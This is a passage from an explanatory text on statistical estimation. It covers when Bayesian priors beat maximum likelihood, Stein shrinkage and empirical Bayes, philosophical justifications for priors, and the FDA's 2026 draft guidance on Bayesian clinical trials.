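Spanos, who defended maximum likelihood in the example of the nurse's paired blood pressure readings, thinks that Wald's framework misrepresents frequentist inference because it ranks rules by their losses over all the values θ might have. He argues that a frequentist cares only about how well a procedure can pinpoint the one true value that produced the data. He therefore considers consistency a better minimum standard than admissibility. The rule that always estimates 40% is not consistent, because data from more patients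 never bring its estimate closer to the truth.

Spanos is right that absurd rules can be admissible. But nobody knows which value produced the data, so a frequentist who promises good performance at the true value has to show it for every value that might be the true one. Neyman's 95% confidence intervals, for example, are useful because 95% of them contain θ, whatever its value.

Consistency is also little help with 12 patients. The posterior mean under Beta(8,12) (34%) and the proportion of responders (25%) are both consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Even a rule that reports 40% for every trial with fewer than 1,000 patients and the proportion of responders for larger trials is consistent.

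Another way to answer the objection is to compare two rules at the true value alone and ask which priors would make the Bayesian's rule better there.

### When the prior wins at the true value

Samaniego and Reneau (1994), in *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, treated the dispute as a contest between a Bayesian and the best frequentist estimator, with squared error as the loss. The contest covers a broad class of standard models, including the binomial and the normal. Let F be an unbiased estimate with variance V, such as a proportion or an average, and let g be the Bayesian's prior guess. The Bayesian reports

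B = aF + (1 − a)g,

where a is the weight on the data. In the drug trial, a is 12/32 and g is 40%.

The frequentist's risk is V. The Bayesian's estimate has variance a²V and bias (1 − a)(g − θ), so it has the lower risk if

a²V + (1 − a)²(g − θ)² < V.

Moving a²V to the right-hand side gives (1 − a)²(g − θ)² < (1 − a)(1 + a)V. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)²V then gives the condition

(g − θ)²/V < (1 + a)/(1 − a).

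The left-hand side measures how wrong the guess is, relative to the sampling error. The right-hand side depends only on a, the weight on the data. It is never less than 1, so a guess within one standard error of the truth lowers the risk whatever its weight. It grows without limit as a approaches 1, so even a very poor guess lowers the risk if its weight is small enough. A Bayesian who puts 80% of the weight on the data breaks even with a guess three standard errors from the truth. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, sum up the theorem by saying that the Bayesian loses only by being both "misguided" and "stubborn", that is, by making a poor guess and giving it too much weight.

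Samaniego and Reneau concluded from the theorem that which method is better depends crucially on the quality of the prior information. In *Fatherly Advice*, Samaniego (2010) describes a growing appreciation of Bayesian methods and a lasting scepticism about using them everywhere.

The condition is easier to use with the prior weight m in place of a. Write v for the variance of a single observation, which is θ(1 − θ) for a patient's response. Then V = v/n and a = n/(n + m), and the condition becomes

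(g − θ)² < v(1/n + 2/m).

As the trial grows, 1/n approaches zero and 2/m stays the same. So if the squared error of the guess is below 2v/m, the prior lowers the risk at every sample size. If it is above 2v/m, the prior lowers the risk only in trials below a certain size.

### The guess of 40% in the drug trial

With 12 patients and a prior weight of 20, the posterior mean has a lower mean squared error than the proportion of responders when (0.40 − θ)² < 0.183 θ(1 − θ), which means a true response rate between about 22% and 61%. A doctor whose beliefs follow Beta(8,12) gives that range a probability of 93%. If the true rate is between 27% and 54%, even guessing 40% without data from the trial has a lower mean squared error than the proportion of responders.

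Suppose the true rate is 25%, so the guess is wrong by 15 points. The prior still lowers the risk with 12 patients, from 0.0156 to 0.0110. It worsens the estimate in the trial with 3 responders, where maximum likelihood gives exactly 25%. But other trials of 12 patients would give 8% or 50%, and the prior reduces those errors by more than it adds to the rest. At 50 patients, the two risks are equal. In larger trials, the prior raises the risk slightly compared with maximum likelihood. The increase peaks at 2.9% with 120 patients and falls to 0.6% by 1,200.

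If the true rate is 10%, the estimate that uses the prior has nearly five times the risk of maximum likelihood with 12 patients, and its risk is still 29% higher with 1,200.

The risk a²V + (1 − a)²(g − θ)² is smallest when the guess has weight m = v/(g − θ)², whatever the size of the trial. If the true rate is 25%, this ideal weight is 0.1875/0.0225, or about 8 patients, and the risk with 12 patients falls to 0.0092. By the condition above, a prior with up to twice the ideal weight lowers the risk at every sample size. If the true rate is 10%, the ideal weight is one patient, which lowers the risk with 12 patients by only 8%. Even a bad guess lowers the risk if its weight is small enough, but the gain is small, and the doctors could calculate the ideal weight only if they already knew θ.

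The statisticians can estimate the ideal weight if θ varies across many drugs. In the general form of the contest, θ has a true distribution that neither statistician knows, and the same formulas hold with v and (g − θ)² replaced by their averages over that distribution. Suppose the new drug is a random draw from a register whose response rates follow Beta(8,12). The average of v is 0.2286 and the average of (g − θ)² is 0.0114, so the ideal weight is 20. With 12 patients, the prior then lowers the average risk from 0.0190 to 0.0071. If the rates in the register instead vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points rather than 10.7, the ideal weight is about 10. A doctor who used 20 would be overconfident but would still lower the average risk by more than a third compared with maximum likelihood.

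For a response rate, the harm from a bad guess is limited because θ must lie between 0% and 100%, but a normal mean has no such bounds. The prior centred on 130 had the weight of one blood pressure reading against three, so a is 3/4 and the threshold is 7. The variance of the average is 12, so the prior lowers the risk if the true mean is within about 9 points of 130 (√(7 × 12) ≈ 9.2). If the true mean is 150, the risk is 32 with the prior and 12 without it. At 170, the risk with the prior is 107. A heavy-tailed prior would limit this harm.

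### Ninety-nine students' guesses

The theorem does not show how often real people are both misguided and stubborn. Neath and Langenfeld describe an experiment in which Samaniego asked 99 students what proportion of the 758 pages in an edition of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage* begin with a word of six or more letters. Each student gave a prior guess and the weight they would put on the data from a random sample of 10 pages. The students' Bayesian estimates were compared with the proportion of sampled pages that began with such a word.

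The true proportion was 228 out of 758, or 30.1%, so the standard error of the sample proportion was 14.5 points. At this true value, 88 of the 99 students had an estimator with lower risk than the frequentist's. Sixty-six of them had guesses within one standard error of the truth, so their guesses alone, without any data, would have had lower risk. Of the other 33 students, 22 still did better than the frequentist because they gave the data enough weight. One of these guessed 73% but put 80% of the weight on the data.

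That student's prior barely lowered the risk, which was 0.0208 against 0.0210 for the sample proportion. This is better evidence that a bad guess is harmless when it gets modest weight than that bad guesses are useful.

The experiment's design also favoured the students. Ten pages give a noisy estimate, and people who read English have a rough sense of how long its words are. With 100 pages, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and a guess alone would have to be that close to beat the sample. Neath and Langenfeld consider the setting realistic because practitioners often know something about a quantity without being able to express it precisely. This seems fair for a drug similar to earlier ones, but less so for the first drug of a new kind.

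A prior can lower the error of an estimate and still mislead people about its accuracy. Neath and Langenfeld also compared the students' 95% ranges with the frequentist's, using a loss that penalizes both the width of a range and the distance by which it misses. The students did even better on this measure, with 90 of the 99 beating the frequentist. But 14 of those 90 had ranges that would contain the truth in fewer than 95% of samples. The worst range came from a student who guessed 11% and put only 30% of the weight on the data. It would contain the truth in only 69% of samples, even though the student's point estimate had a risk about 6% lower than the sample proportion's.

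## Estimating many quantities at once

The ideal weight for a prior guess about a single response rate depends on how far the guess is from the true rate, which is unknown. With several quantities to estimate, a statistician can use the data to gauge how far the guesses tend to miss, and so get a lower expected total error than maximum likelihood, whatever the true values are.

### Stein's result

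Suppose researchers measure the effects of k drugs. The measurements Xᵢ are independent and normal, each with its own unknown mean θᵢ and a variance of 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Maximum likelihood estimates each θᵢ by Xᵢ, and its total risk, or expected loss, is k. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Stein (1956) proved that this estimator is admissible for one or two means, but that for three or more another estimator has a lower total risk at every combination of true means. Stein had previously been convinced that the usual estimator must be admissible.

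Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for a better rule:

estimate of θᵢ = (1 − (k − 2)/S) Xᵢ, where S = X₁² + … + Xₖ².

If three drugs have measured effects of 1, 2 and 2, the sum of squares S is 9 and the shrinkage factor is 1 − 1/9, so the estimates are 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. If the third measurement had been 4, S would be 21 and the estimate for the first drug would be 0.95, even though its own measurement was the same. With 20 measurements whose squares averaged 3, as in the first example, the factor would be 0.7.

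### Why pulling the estimates in helps

Noise inflates the squares of the measurements on average. Each Xᵢ² averages θᵢ² + 1, so their sum S averages T + k, where T is the sum of the squared true means. The same inflation caused the overestimate of the ten drugs' total effect under the flat prior. Multiplying every measurement by a constant c gives a total risk of c²k + (1 − c)²T, which is lowest at c = 1 − k/(T + k). T is unknown, but S estimates T + k, which suggests the factor 1 − k/S.

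With 100 drugs and T equal to 100, S is about 200 and the factor is about one half. The total risk is then about 50, against 100 for maximum likelihood. Multiplying the measurements by 0.71 would restore the correct total length but give a risk of 59. The best factor is smaller because noise changes the direction of the list of measurements as well as its length.

This argument is loose when k is small, but the exact calculation is short. The risk of the rule (1 − b/S)Xᵢ is

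k − 2b E[Σ Xᵢ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)/S] + b² E[1/S].

For a normal variable with variance 1, integration by parts turns the average of (Xᵢ − θᵢ) times a function into the average slope of that function. The slope of Xᵢ/S is 1/S − 2Xᵢ²/S², and the k slopes add up to (k − 2)/S. The risk is therefore

k − [2b(k − 2) − b²] E[1/S].

If k is at least 3, any b between 0 and 2(k − 2) lowers the risk, and b = k − 2 lowers it most. If k is 1 or 2, no positive b lowers it. Stigler (1990) complained that the usual proofs convince readers "without really illuminating the reasons that it works", but this proof at least shows why k must be at least 3.

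When every true mean is zero, E[1/S] equals 1/(k − 2), so the total risk is 2 whether there are 3 drugs or 3,000. The risk rises towards k as the true means move away from zero, but always stays below k.

The researchers can shrink the measurements towards any guesses they choose in advance, one for each drug, instead of towards zero. The risk is then 2 if all the guesses are correct. Stein noted that any admissible rule for three or more means involves an arbitrary choice. The weight on the guesses, (k − 2)/S, falls as the measurements land farther from them, which protects the researchers from a bad choice in a way that a Bayesian's fixed prior weight would not.

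The formula can give estimates with the wrong sign. If the three measurements are all 0.5, S is 0.75 and the factor is −1/3, so the estimates are negative even though every measurement is positive. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, replace a negative factor with zero. This lowers the risk for all true means, so the James–Stein estimator is inadmissible too.

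### Estimating the prior from the data

The same formula follows from a Bayesian model. Suppose the true means come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The posterior mean of θᵢ is then

μ + (1 − 1/(1 + τ²))(Xᵢ − μ).

If the researchers know μ but not τ², they can estimate τ² from the spread of the measurements, because each Xᵢ is normal with mean μ and variance 1 + τ². If S is now the sum of (Xᵢ − μ)², then (k − 2)/S averages exactly 1/(1 + τ²) over repeated samples. Substituting (k − 2)/S for 1/(1 + τ²) in the Bayes estimator gives the James–Stein estimator. Efron and Morris calculate that, on average, this estimator achieves (k − 2)/k of the reduction in risk that the true prior would bring, which is a third with three means and 98% with 100.

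Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, credits the general idea to Robbins, who developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. Robbins showed that the prior need not be normal, or even have a known shape. Suppose a clinic counts seizures among 1,000 patients over a month, and each patient's count follows a Poisson distribution with that patient's own rate. Multiplying the Poisson probability of x seizures by the rate gives x + 1 times the probability of x + 1 seizures. The posterior mean rate for a patient with x seizures is therefore

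(x + 1) × (share of patients with x + 1 seizures)/(share with x).

If 500 patients had no seizures in a month and 200 had one, the estimated rate for a patient with none is 200/500, or 0.4 a month, whereas maximum likelihood gives zero.

The second statistician's prior for the drug trial could have come from earlier data. Suppose many earlier drugs of the same kind were each tested on 12 patients, and the observed response rates averaged 40% with a variance of 0.0305. Sampling error accounts for about 0.0190 of that variance, which leaves about 0.0114 for real differences between the drugs. The beta distribution with that mean and the remaining variance is Beta(8,12), which has the weight of 20 patients. If the observed rates had varied no more than expected from sampling error, the estimated weight would have been infinite, and the best estimate for the new drug would have been 40% whatever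 its own trial found.

### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians were slow to use Stein's result. Efron and Morris recall that Tukey told a 1972 meeting that the savings would not exceed ten percent in practice. They tested this by predicting batting averages (hits per official at-bat) for the rest of the 1970 season for 18 major-league players who had 45 at-bats early in it. They included Roberto Clemente because an exceptional hitter should be a hard case for shrinkage. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats in two weekly reports.

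Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that each had a variance close to 1, whatever the player's ability. They then shrank the transformed averages towards the average of the 18, about .265 on the original scale. Estimating that average uses one more degree of freedom, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 in the formula. Each estimate kept only 21% of the player's distance from the group, as if the prior were worth about 170 at-bats. The table shows five of the players, with the total squared error on the transformed scale. In the "capped" column, there is a limit on how far shrinkage can move any one player.

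| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein | Capped | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |
| Total error, all 18 players | 17.56 | 5.01 | 5.83 | |

Shrinkage cut the total error by a factor of 3.5 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. The normal model with the estimated prior predicts total errors of about 18 without shrinkage and 6 with it, so the result is not a fluke, even though the sample is small. Efron and Morris also state that they considered only this example and two others for the paper. Measuring error against the averages for the rest of the season slightly understates the advantage of shrinkage, because those averages are noisy too (Alvis had only 70 more at-bats),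 and that noise adds the same amount to every method's expected error.

### Who pays for the lower total

The theorem concerns the total error, and individual estimates can get much worse. Suppose that 99 of 100 drugs have no effect and one has an effect of 10. S is about 200, so the James–Stein estimator roughly halves every measurement. The squared error for the 99 useless drugs falls from 99 to about 25. But the estimate for the one useful drug is about 5, so its squared error rises from 1 to about 25, even though the total error halves. Stein described this case in general terms, warned that such a concentration of error may be intolerable for some purposes, and advised splitting a large collection into groups before shrinking.

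Efron and Morris offer a different remedy called limited translation. It follows the James–Stein estimate but lets no estimate move more than a fixed distance from its own measurement. In the baseball data, a limit of 0.68 standard deviations reduces the largest possible risk for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for maximum likelihood, and keeps 80% of James–Stein's reduction in total risk. The limit improved Clemente's estimate but made Munson's worse, because Munson's poor start was bad luck. The total error rose from 5.01 to 5.83, though a slightly looser limit would have lowered it to about 4.5.

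The theorem also holds when the quantities are unrelated. In 1951 Robbins imagined pooling measurements of an Ecuadorian butterfly, a Maryland oyster and a star's temperature. Walters, who quotes the example, asks whether an economist should shrink estimates of the elasticity of labour supply, the return to schooling and the link between parents' and children's incomes towards one another. Doing so would still lower the total risk if each error is measured in units of its standard error.

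Calculating the gain resolves part of the puzzle. If three unrelated quantities each lie 10 standard errors from the guesses, the James–Stein estimator lowers the total risk from 3 to about 2.997. The gain is large only when the guesses are close to the truth relative to the noise, and good guesses about unrelated things are hard to find. The rest of the puzzle concerns the loss function. Walters answers that it is hard to imagine a decision for which the total error across unrelated quantities matters. A school district that rates all its schools cares about the total, but a biologist studying the butterfly has no reason to accept a worse estimate of it in exchange for a better estimate of the star.

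The result depends on summing the losses. Stein remarked that little or no improvement may be possible if the loss is instead the largest single error in the list. James and Stein showed that shrinkage still helps when the loss levels off as the total squared error grows, so the result does not depend on the loss growing without limit, as some people had suspected. They also stated, without proof, a version for errors that are not normal.

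### A frequentist theorem or a discovered prior

The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* calls the theorem a strong frequentist defeat for maximum likelihood, because it holds for every fixed list of true means and makes no Bayesian assumptions. On this reading, the normal prior is only a way to find a good formula. Walters recommends this view to economists who dislike treating a city's schools as random draws. If a study covers every school in Boston, the schools were not drawn from a larger population, yet shrinkage still lowers the total error.

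A Bayesian can reply that the formula works because it estimates a prior from the data. The 17 other players are evidence about what major-league hitters are like, and so about the 18th. Stigler did not find this explanation fully satisfactory, because it needs assumptions that Stein did not make. A strict Bayesian objects that a prior should not depend on the data being analyzed, whereas empirical Bayes estimates the prior from those data and then treats the estimate as exact. The stricter approach also puts a prior on μ and τ² and averages over them, so the final answer reflects the uncertainty about τ².

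Only the frequentist theorem guarantees a lower total risk when the true means follow no particular pattern, but it gives no guidance on which quantities to group together. The Bayesian reading is more useful for that choice. For example, anyone who knew Clemente's record from earlier seasons would not have treated him as a typical member of the group.

The theorem alone is no reason for the doctors with 3 responders among 12 patients to report 34% rather than 25%. It guarantees no improvement for a single mean, and Stein pointed out that if only one mean matters, other unknown means cannot make it easier to estimate. Data on earlier drugs help the doctors only if the new drug resembles those drugs, and deciding whether it does takes judgement about the drugs, which a theorem cannot replace.

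### When precision predicts the true value

Shrinkage can change a ranking when some measurements are noisier than others. In another example, Efron and Morris estimated how common the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to the rate predicted from each city's age distribution. The highest measured rate was 29% above the prediction, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage reduced it to 3.5%. The second highest was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced it only to 19%, which made it the highest estimate.

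This reordering assumes that noisy and precise measurements come from the same distribution of true values, which Walters gives reasons to doubt. Teachers improve with experience and weaker teachers leave sooner, so there are more data on good teachers. Better hospitals also attract more patients. If true values vary more where the standard errors are larger, shrinking noisy estimates harder can lead us to choose worse units than we would using the raw estimates.

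Suppose 18% of heart-attack patients die at small hospitals, compared with an average of 16% across all hospitals. A formula that moves each small hospital's rate four-fifths of the way toward that average will report 16.4% for them on average, so the hospitals with the least data will look safer than they are. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015), Edward George and colleagues conclude that Hospital Compare, the Medicare website that published hospital death rates, systematically underestimated mortality at hospitals with few patients. They attribute the error to the site's method of adjusting for differences between patients, so shrinkage may not be the whole cause. According to Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*, their data covered 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals, and the error was worst at the smallest hospitals.

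*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen 2022; published in Econometrica, 2026) studies economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, measured, for example, by the probability that a Black child of poor parents grows up to have a high income. Neighbourhoods with many poor Black households give more precise estimates because they supply more data, but they also tend to have lower mobility. Standard shrinkage pulls the noisier estimates from other neighbourhoods down toward the overall average, so it underrates many of the best ones.

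Chen's method first estimates the average and spread of the true values at each level of precision. It then rescales the data so that precision no longer predicts the true value, estimates the shape of the remaining distribution, and shrinks each neighbourhood towards the average for neighbourhoods with similar standard errors. In simulations based on 15 measures of mobility, the method captured over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. The standard method captured 70% on average and 50% for some measures.

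Chen also tested how well each method picks out high-mobility neighbourhoods. For several measures, standard shrinkage chose worse neighbourhoods than the raw estimates. But for the measure that a housing programme in Seattle used, the dependence was mild and standard shrinkage still beat the raw estimates.

Walters checked for the same problem among 46 Boston middle schools, estimating each school's effect on mathematics scores after adjusting for pupils' earlier results and backgrounds. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.221, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores, or 0.197 after removing noise. A regression of the estimated effects on the logarithm of their standard errors gave a slope of 0.246 with a standard error of 0.231, so Walters kept the standard method. With so few schools, the test could easily have missed a real dependence between the effects and their standard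 errors.

Walters calculated that shrinkage reduced the total squared error by 36%. Shrinking the estimates for charter schools and district schools towards separate averages reduced it by 47%. Unlike the baseball figures, these percentages come from the model's own variances, because nobody can observe a school's true effect.

*Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) uses a model like Chen's but puts priors on the unknown average, spread and shape, as a strict Bayesian would. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) adapts its intervals to the case where precision predicts the true value, but leaves the full theory to future work. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) points out that analysts usually fit the prior by maximising a likelihood, which doesn't measure how good the resulting ranking will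 be.

Deciding what to do about a school can require more than a good estimate of its effect. Walters considers an administrator who wants to close schools whose true effect is below a cutoff. If wrongly closing a school is three times as harmful as wrongly keeping one open, the administrator should close a school only when the posterior probability that its effect is below the cutoff is at least 75%. The administrator may then close one school but not another with the same posterior mean below the cutoff, and the school with the noisier estimate is more likely to stay open.

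## What justifies a prior

The statistician who reported 34% for the drug trial used a prior based on earlier drugs, with a mean response rate of 40% and the weight of 20 patients. That prior moved the estimate by nine percentage points, so it needs a justification. Statisticians have justified priors as descriptions of a real population of cases, as statements of one coherent person's beliefs, or as results of a formal rule.

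The least controversial priors come from known populations. Even Neyman would have accepted one if the new drug were a random draw from a register of drugs with known response rates. The difficulty is choosing the register. Suppose it lists 30 drugs with an average rate of 40% but omits another 10, averaging 20%, that companies abandoned without publishing the results. The average for all 40 drugs is 35%, and using that as the prior mean, with the same weight, lowers the estimate from 34% to 31%.

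Formal rules such as Jeffreys's do not require a register or anyone's opinion, but different rules give different priors for the same response rate, and they leave out what people know about earlier drugs. Most arguments for informative priors therefore appeal to a population or to belief.

### What the betting argument proves

Ramsey and de Finetti independently argued that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a doctor names a price at which they will either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if a claim is true.

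1. The price must lie between £0 and £1. A doctor who pays £1.10 for the ticket loses at least 10p whatever happens.
2. Prices for claims that exclude each other must add up. Suppose the doctor prices "the response rate is below 30%" at 20p, "it is between 30% and 50%" at 50p, and "it is at most 50%" at 60p. An opponent sells the doctor the first two tickets for 70p and buys the third for 60p. If the rate is at most 50%, the doctor collects £1 and pays out £1. If it is higher, no ticket pays. Either way the doctor has lost 10p. If the third price were 80p, the opponent would reverse the trades. Only 70p is safe.
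3. The price of a conditional bet must follow Bayes' theorem. Let H be "the rate is 25%" and D be "three of the 12 patients respond". A conditional ticket costs c, pays £1 if H and D are both true, and refunds c if D is false. The doctor could get the same payments by buying a ticket on "H and D" together with one that pays c if D is false. The costs must match, so c = P(H and D) + c(1 − P(D)), which gives c = P(H and D)/P(D).

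For the doctor who thought rates of 25% and 40% equally probable, c is 0.129/0.200, or 65p, which matches the posterior probability of 65%.

Conversely, nobody can trap a person in a sure loss if that person's prices obey these rules. The argument therefore gives no reason to choose one proper prior over another, because all of them avoid a sure loss. Beta(8,12) does, and so does Beta(12,8), which would give an estimate of 47% after 3 of 12 patients responded. Even a prior that puts all its probability on 40% does, although no trial could change it.

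The argument has two other gaps. The most people will pay for a ticket is often less than the least they would sell it for, and many different priors fit between the two prices. Also, the third step covers only bets the doctor makes before the trial, so it shows that the doctor's prior and conditional prices must be consistent with each other. It doesn't show that the doctor must keep to those conditional prices after seeing the results. That requires a further argument about people who announce in advance how they will change their prices.

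Savage avoided money by starting from preferences between actions. One of his axioms is that, if two actions have the same consequence when an event does not happen, the choice between them should not depend on what that consequence is. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his axioms acts as if they had a probability distribution and maximised expected utility. Ritov accepts the proof but points out that it does not show that these probabilities are the person's beliefs about the world, only that they are weights that reproduce the person's choices. Someone who picks a method for its good long-run performance may also choose as if they had a prior, without believing it.

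Bets on θ also have a practical problem, which is that nobody ever learns the exact response rate, so the tickets never pay. De Finetti solved this by considering only bets on patients. Suppose the doctor regards the patients as exchangeable, meaning that any two sequences of results with the same number of responders have the same price. If the series of patients could continue without end, de Finetti proved that there must be a distribution p(θ) such that

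price of a given sequence with x responders among n = ∫ θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x) p(θ) dθ.

The right-hand side is the usual likelihood averaged over a prior. A doctor who only assigns probabilities to patients' responses therefore has a prior for θ, even if they don't think of θ as random. This is a strong answer to Neyman's objection that a fixed response rate cannot have a distribution. But the theorem holds for every p(θ), so the doctor still needs evidence to choose one.

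### Where the information comes from

Physical limits are the safest basis for a prior. A response rate cannot be below 0% or above 100%, and a star's distance cannot be negative. These limits justify giving some values zero probability, but they don't determine the prior's shape over the remaining values. The limits also need to be real. The doctor who was merely confident that the rate lay between 30% and 60% got an estimate near 30% when the true rate was 25%, however many patients joined the trial.

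Earlier data on the same quantity support a much more informative prior. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Rebyota, a treatment made from gut bacteria, prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included the results of an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. Such a prior is justified to the extent that the two trials measured the same thing in similar patients.

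A prior based on similar cases requires a judgment about how similar they are. For example, companies have used results from adults in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, for children. FDA reviewers accepted this because type 2 diabetes works in much the same way in children as in adults, even though it progresses differently.

Expert judgement can fill the gap where there are no such data, but the analyst has to turn it into a distribution, for example by asking for a range. A doctor who expects a response rate of about 40% and is 90% sure that it lies between 23% and 58% has described Beta(8,12). The analyst can check this by asking about imaginary results. If 5 of 10 patients responded, someone with that prior should raise their estimate from 40% to 43%. A doctor who says 45% is giving the prior a weight of 10 patients, not 20, and should reconsider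 one of the answers. Agreement between the answers shows only that the doctor is consistent. In Samaniego's experiment with the Maugham novel, many students guessed well, yet some of them gave ranges that were much too narrow.

The last source is general knowledge about which values would be absurd. In the logistic regression with the gene variant, a coefficient of 10 would mean that the variant multiplies the odds of responding by about 22,000. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between about 1/134 and 134, which still allows enormous effects but keeps the estimate finite. The FDA warns that when the data contain little information about a parameter, a flatter prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely and have a large effect on the estimate. Analysts sometimes prefer a flatter prior because it seems to assume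 less.

### A prior from 23,551 trials

One prior built from similar cases covers most of medicine. In *The Statistical Properties of RCTs and a Proposal for Shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021) collected the estimated effect and standard error from 23,551 randomised trials in the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews of medical research.

A z-value is an estimate divided by its standard error. It equals the true effect divided by the standard error, which van Zwet and colleagues call the signal-to-noise ratio, plus noise with a variance of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio can't be observed for a single trial, but they worked out its distribution over thousands of trials by fitting a mixture of normal distributions centred on zero to the z-values and subtracting the noise variance of 1 from each component's variance. The same idea is used to estimate the spread of drugs' true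 response rates from the spread of the observed ones.

The ratios were small. A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result, given the true effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%, but van Zwet and colleagues estimated that the median trial's power was only 13%. They also found that an estimate that only just reaches significance at the 5% level can be expected to overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.7. They propose using the distribution of ratios as a prior. With this prior, an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero shrinks to a little over three-fifths of its size, and one 4 standard errors from zero shrinks to about four-fifths.

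This prior is well supported as a description of Cochrane trials, but odd as a description of anyone's belief about one drug. Because it applies to the ratio of effect to standard error, it implies effects half as large in a trial with four times as many patients, which has half the standard error. This may be true of trials in general, since researchers tend to enrol more patients when they expect a smaller effect, but a particular drug's effect does not depend on how many people join the trial. The prior also treats a trial of a well-understood drug like any other trial, so it is best as a default for readers who know nothing specific about the treatment.

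### Guarding against a wrong prior

Even a well-sourced prior can be wrong for the current case. The simplest protection is to reduce its weight. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) treats the two numbers in a beta prior as imaginary counts of patients, which an analyst can discount if the earlier patients may differ from the current ones. Halving both numbers turns Beta(8,12) into Beta(4,6), which has the same mean but the weight of 10 patients instead of 20. The size of the discount is another judgement, unless there are enough earlier trials to measure how much they differ from one another. In the ankylosing spondylitis trial, accounting for that variation reduced the weight of 513 earlier patients to that of about 36.

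A robust mixture makes the discount depend on the data. A mixture of 90% Beta(8,12) and 10% flat prior behaves almost like Beta(8,12) after 3 responders, but the Beta(8,12) component has little influence after 11.

Analysts can also check directly for conflict between the prior and the data by calculating how surprising the result would be under the prior. Under Beta(8,12), the chance of 3 or fewer responders among 12 patients is 28%, compared with 0.3% for 11 or more, so the trial gives no sign of a conflict. The check is weak in small trials because a result like 3 in 12 is unsurprising under many priors, including some that are badly wrong.

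The most informative safeguard for readers is to show the answer under several priors. The table does this for 3 responders among 12 patients.

| Prior | What it represents | Estimate | Probability that the rate exceeds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | Flat prior | 28.6% | 42% |
| Beta(4,6) | Earlier drugs at half weight | 31.8% | 55% |
| Beta(8,12) | Earlier drugs at full weight | 34.4% | 69% |
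| 90% Beta(8,12), 10% flat | Earlier drugs, with some doubt | 34.0% | 67% |
| Beta(4,16) | A sceptic who expects 20% | 21.9% | 13% |

Whether the company should continue developing the drug depends heavily on which row it uses. If it needs a response rate above 30%, the trial alone cannot settle the question, and readers shown only the third row would not see that.

### What the FDA asks of a prior

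US drug approval is a good test of these ideas because companies have a strong interest in favourable priors. The FDA's rules mainly address trials in which a Bayesian analysis provides the primary evidence that a drug is safe and effective. The FDA asks companies to specify the whole prior in the trial's protocol and to justify both the prior and how much it will influence the result.

A more informative prior needs more justification. For a prior that borrows outside data, FDA wants "strong justification". The company should explain why it cannot run a trial without borrowing, why the outside data are relevant, and how much the analysis will rely on them. It should also show that the new trial will itself collect enough data, for example on safety. Before the trial, it should simulate a range of true effects, including no effect, to see what happens if the prior is wrong. FDA adds that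 companies can sometimes benefit from fixing the borrowing method before they see the outside results. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the draft, also lists the quality of the outside data and access to individual patients' records as factors to consider.

Companies must also show that including earlier data will not bias the results, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. A prior that left out the 10 abandoned drugs would fail that test. Becaris Publishing reports that the FDA recommends repeating the analysis with other plausible priors and other amounts of borrowing.

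FDA accepts that the usual 2.5% limit on false positives in a one-sided test may not suit a trial with an informative prior. A company can instead rely directly on the posterior probability that the drug works, provided the prior accurately and comprehensively reflects the outside evidence. FDA also allows sceptical priors, for example after several closely related drugs have failed, though it notes that they have not been standard practice.

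FDA published the guidance as a draft on 12 January 2026, marked it "Not for implementation", and invited comments for 60 days. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reports that PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade association, wants separate expectations for informative and noninformative priors. PhRMA argues that a noninformative prior contains less to justify, and that making the same demands of every prior could discourage companies from using noninformative ones. Separate expectations seem reasonable for large trials, but in small ones the choice between supposedly noninformative priors can matter a great deal, as it did for the side effect that none of the 12 patients had.

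### Is an informative prior fabricated data?

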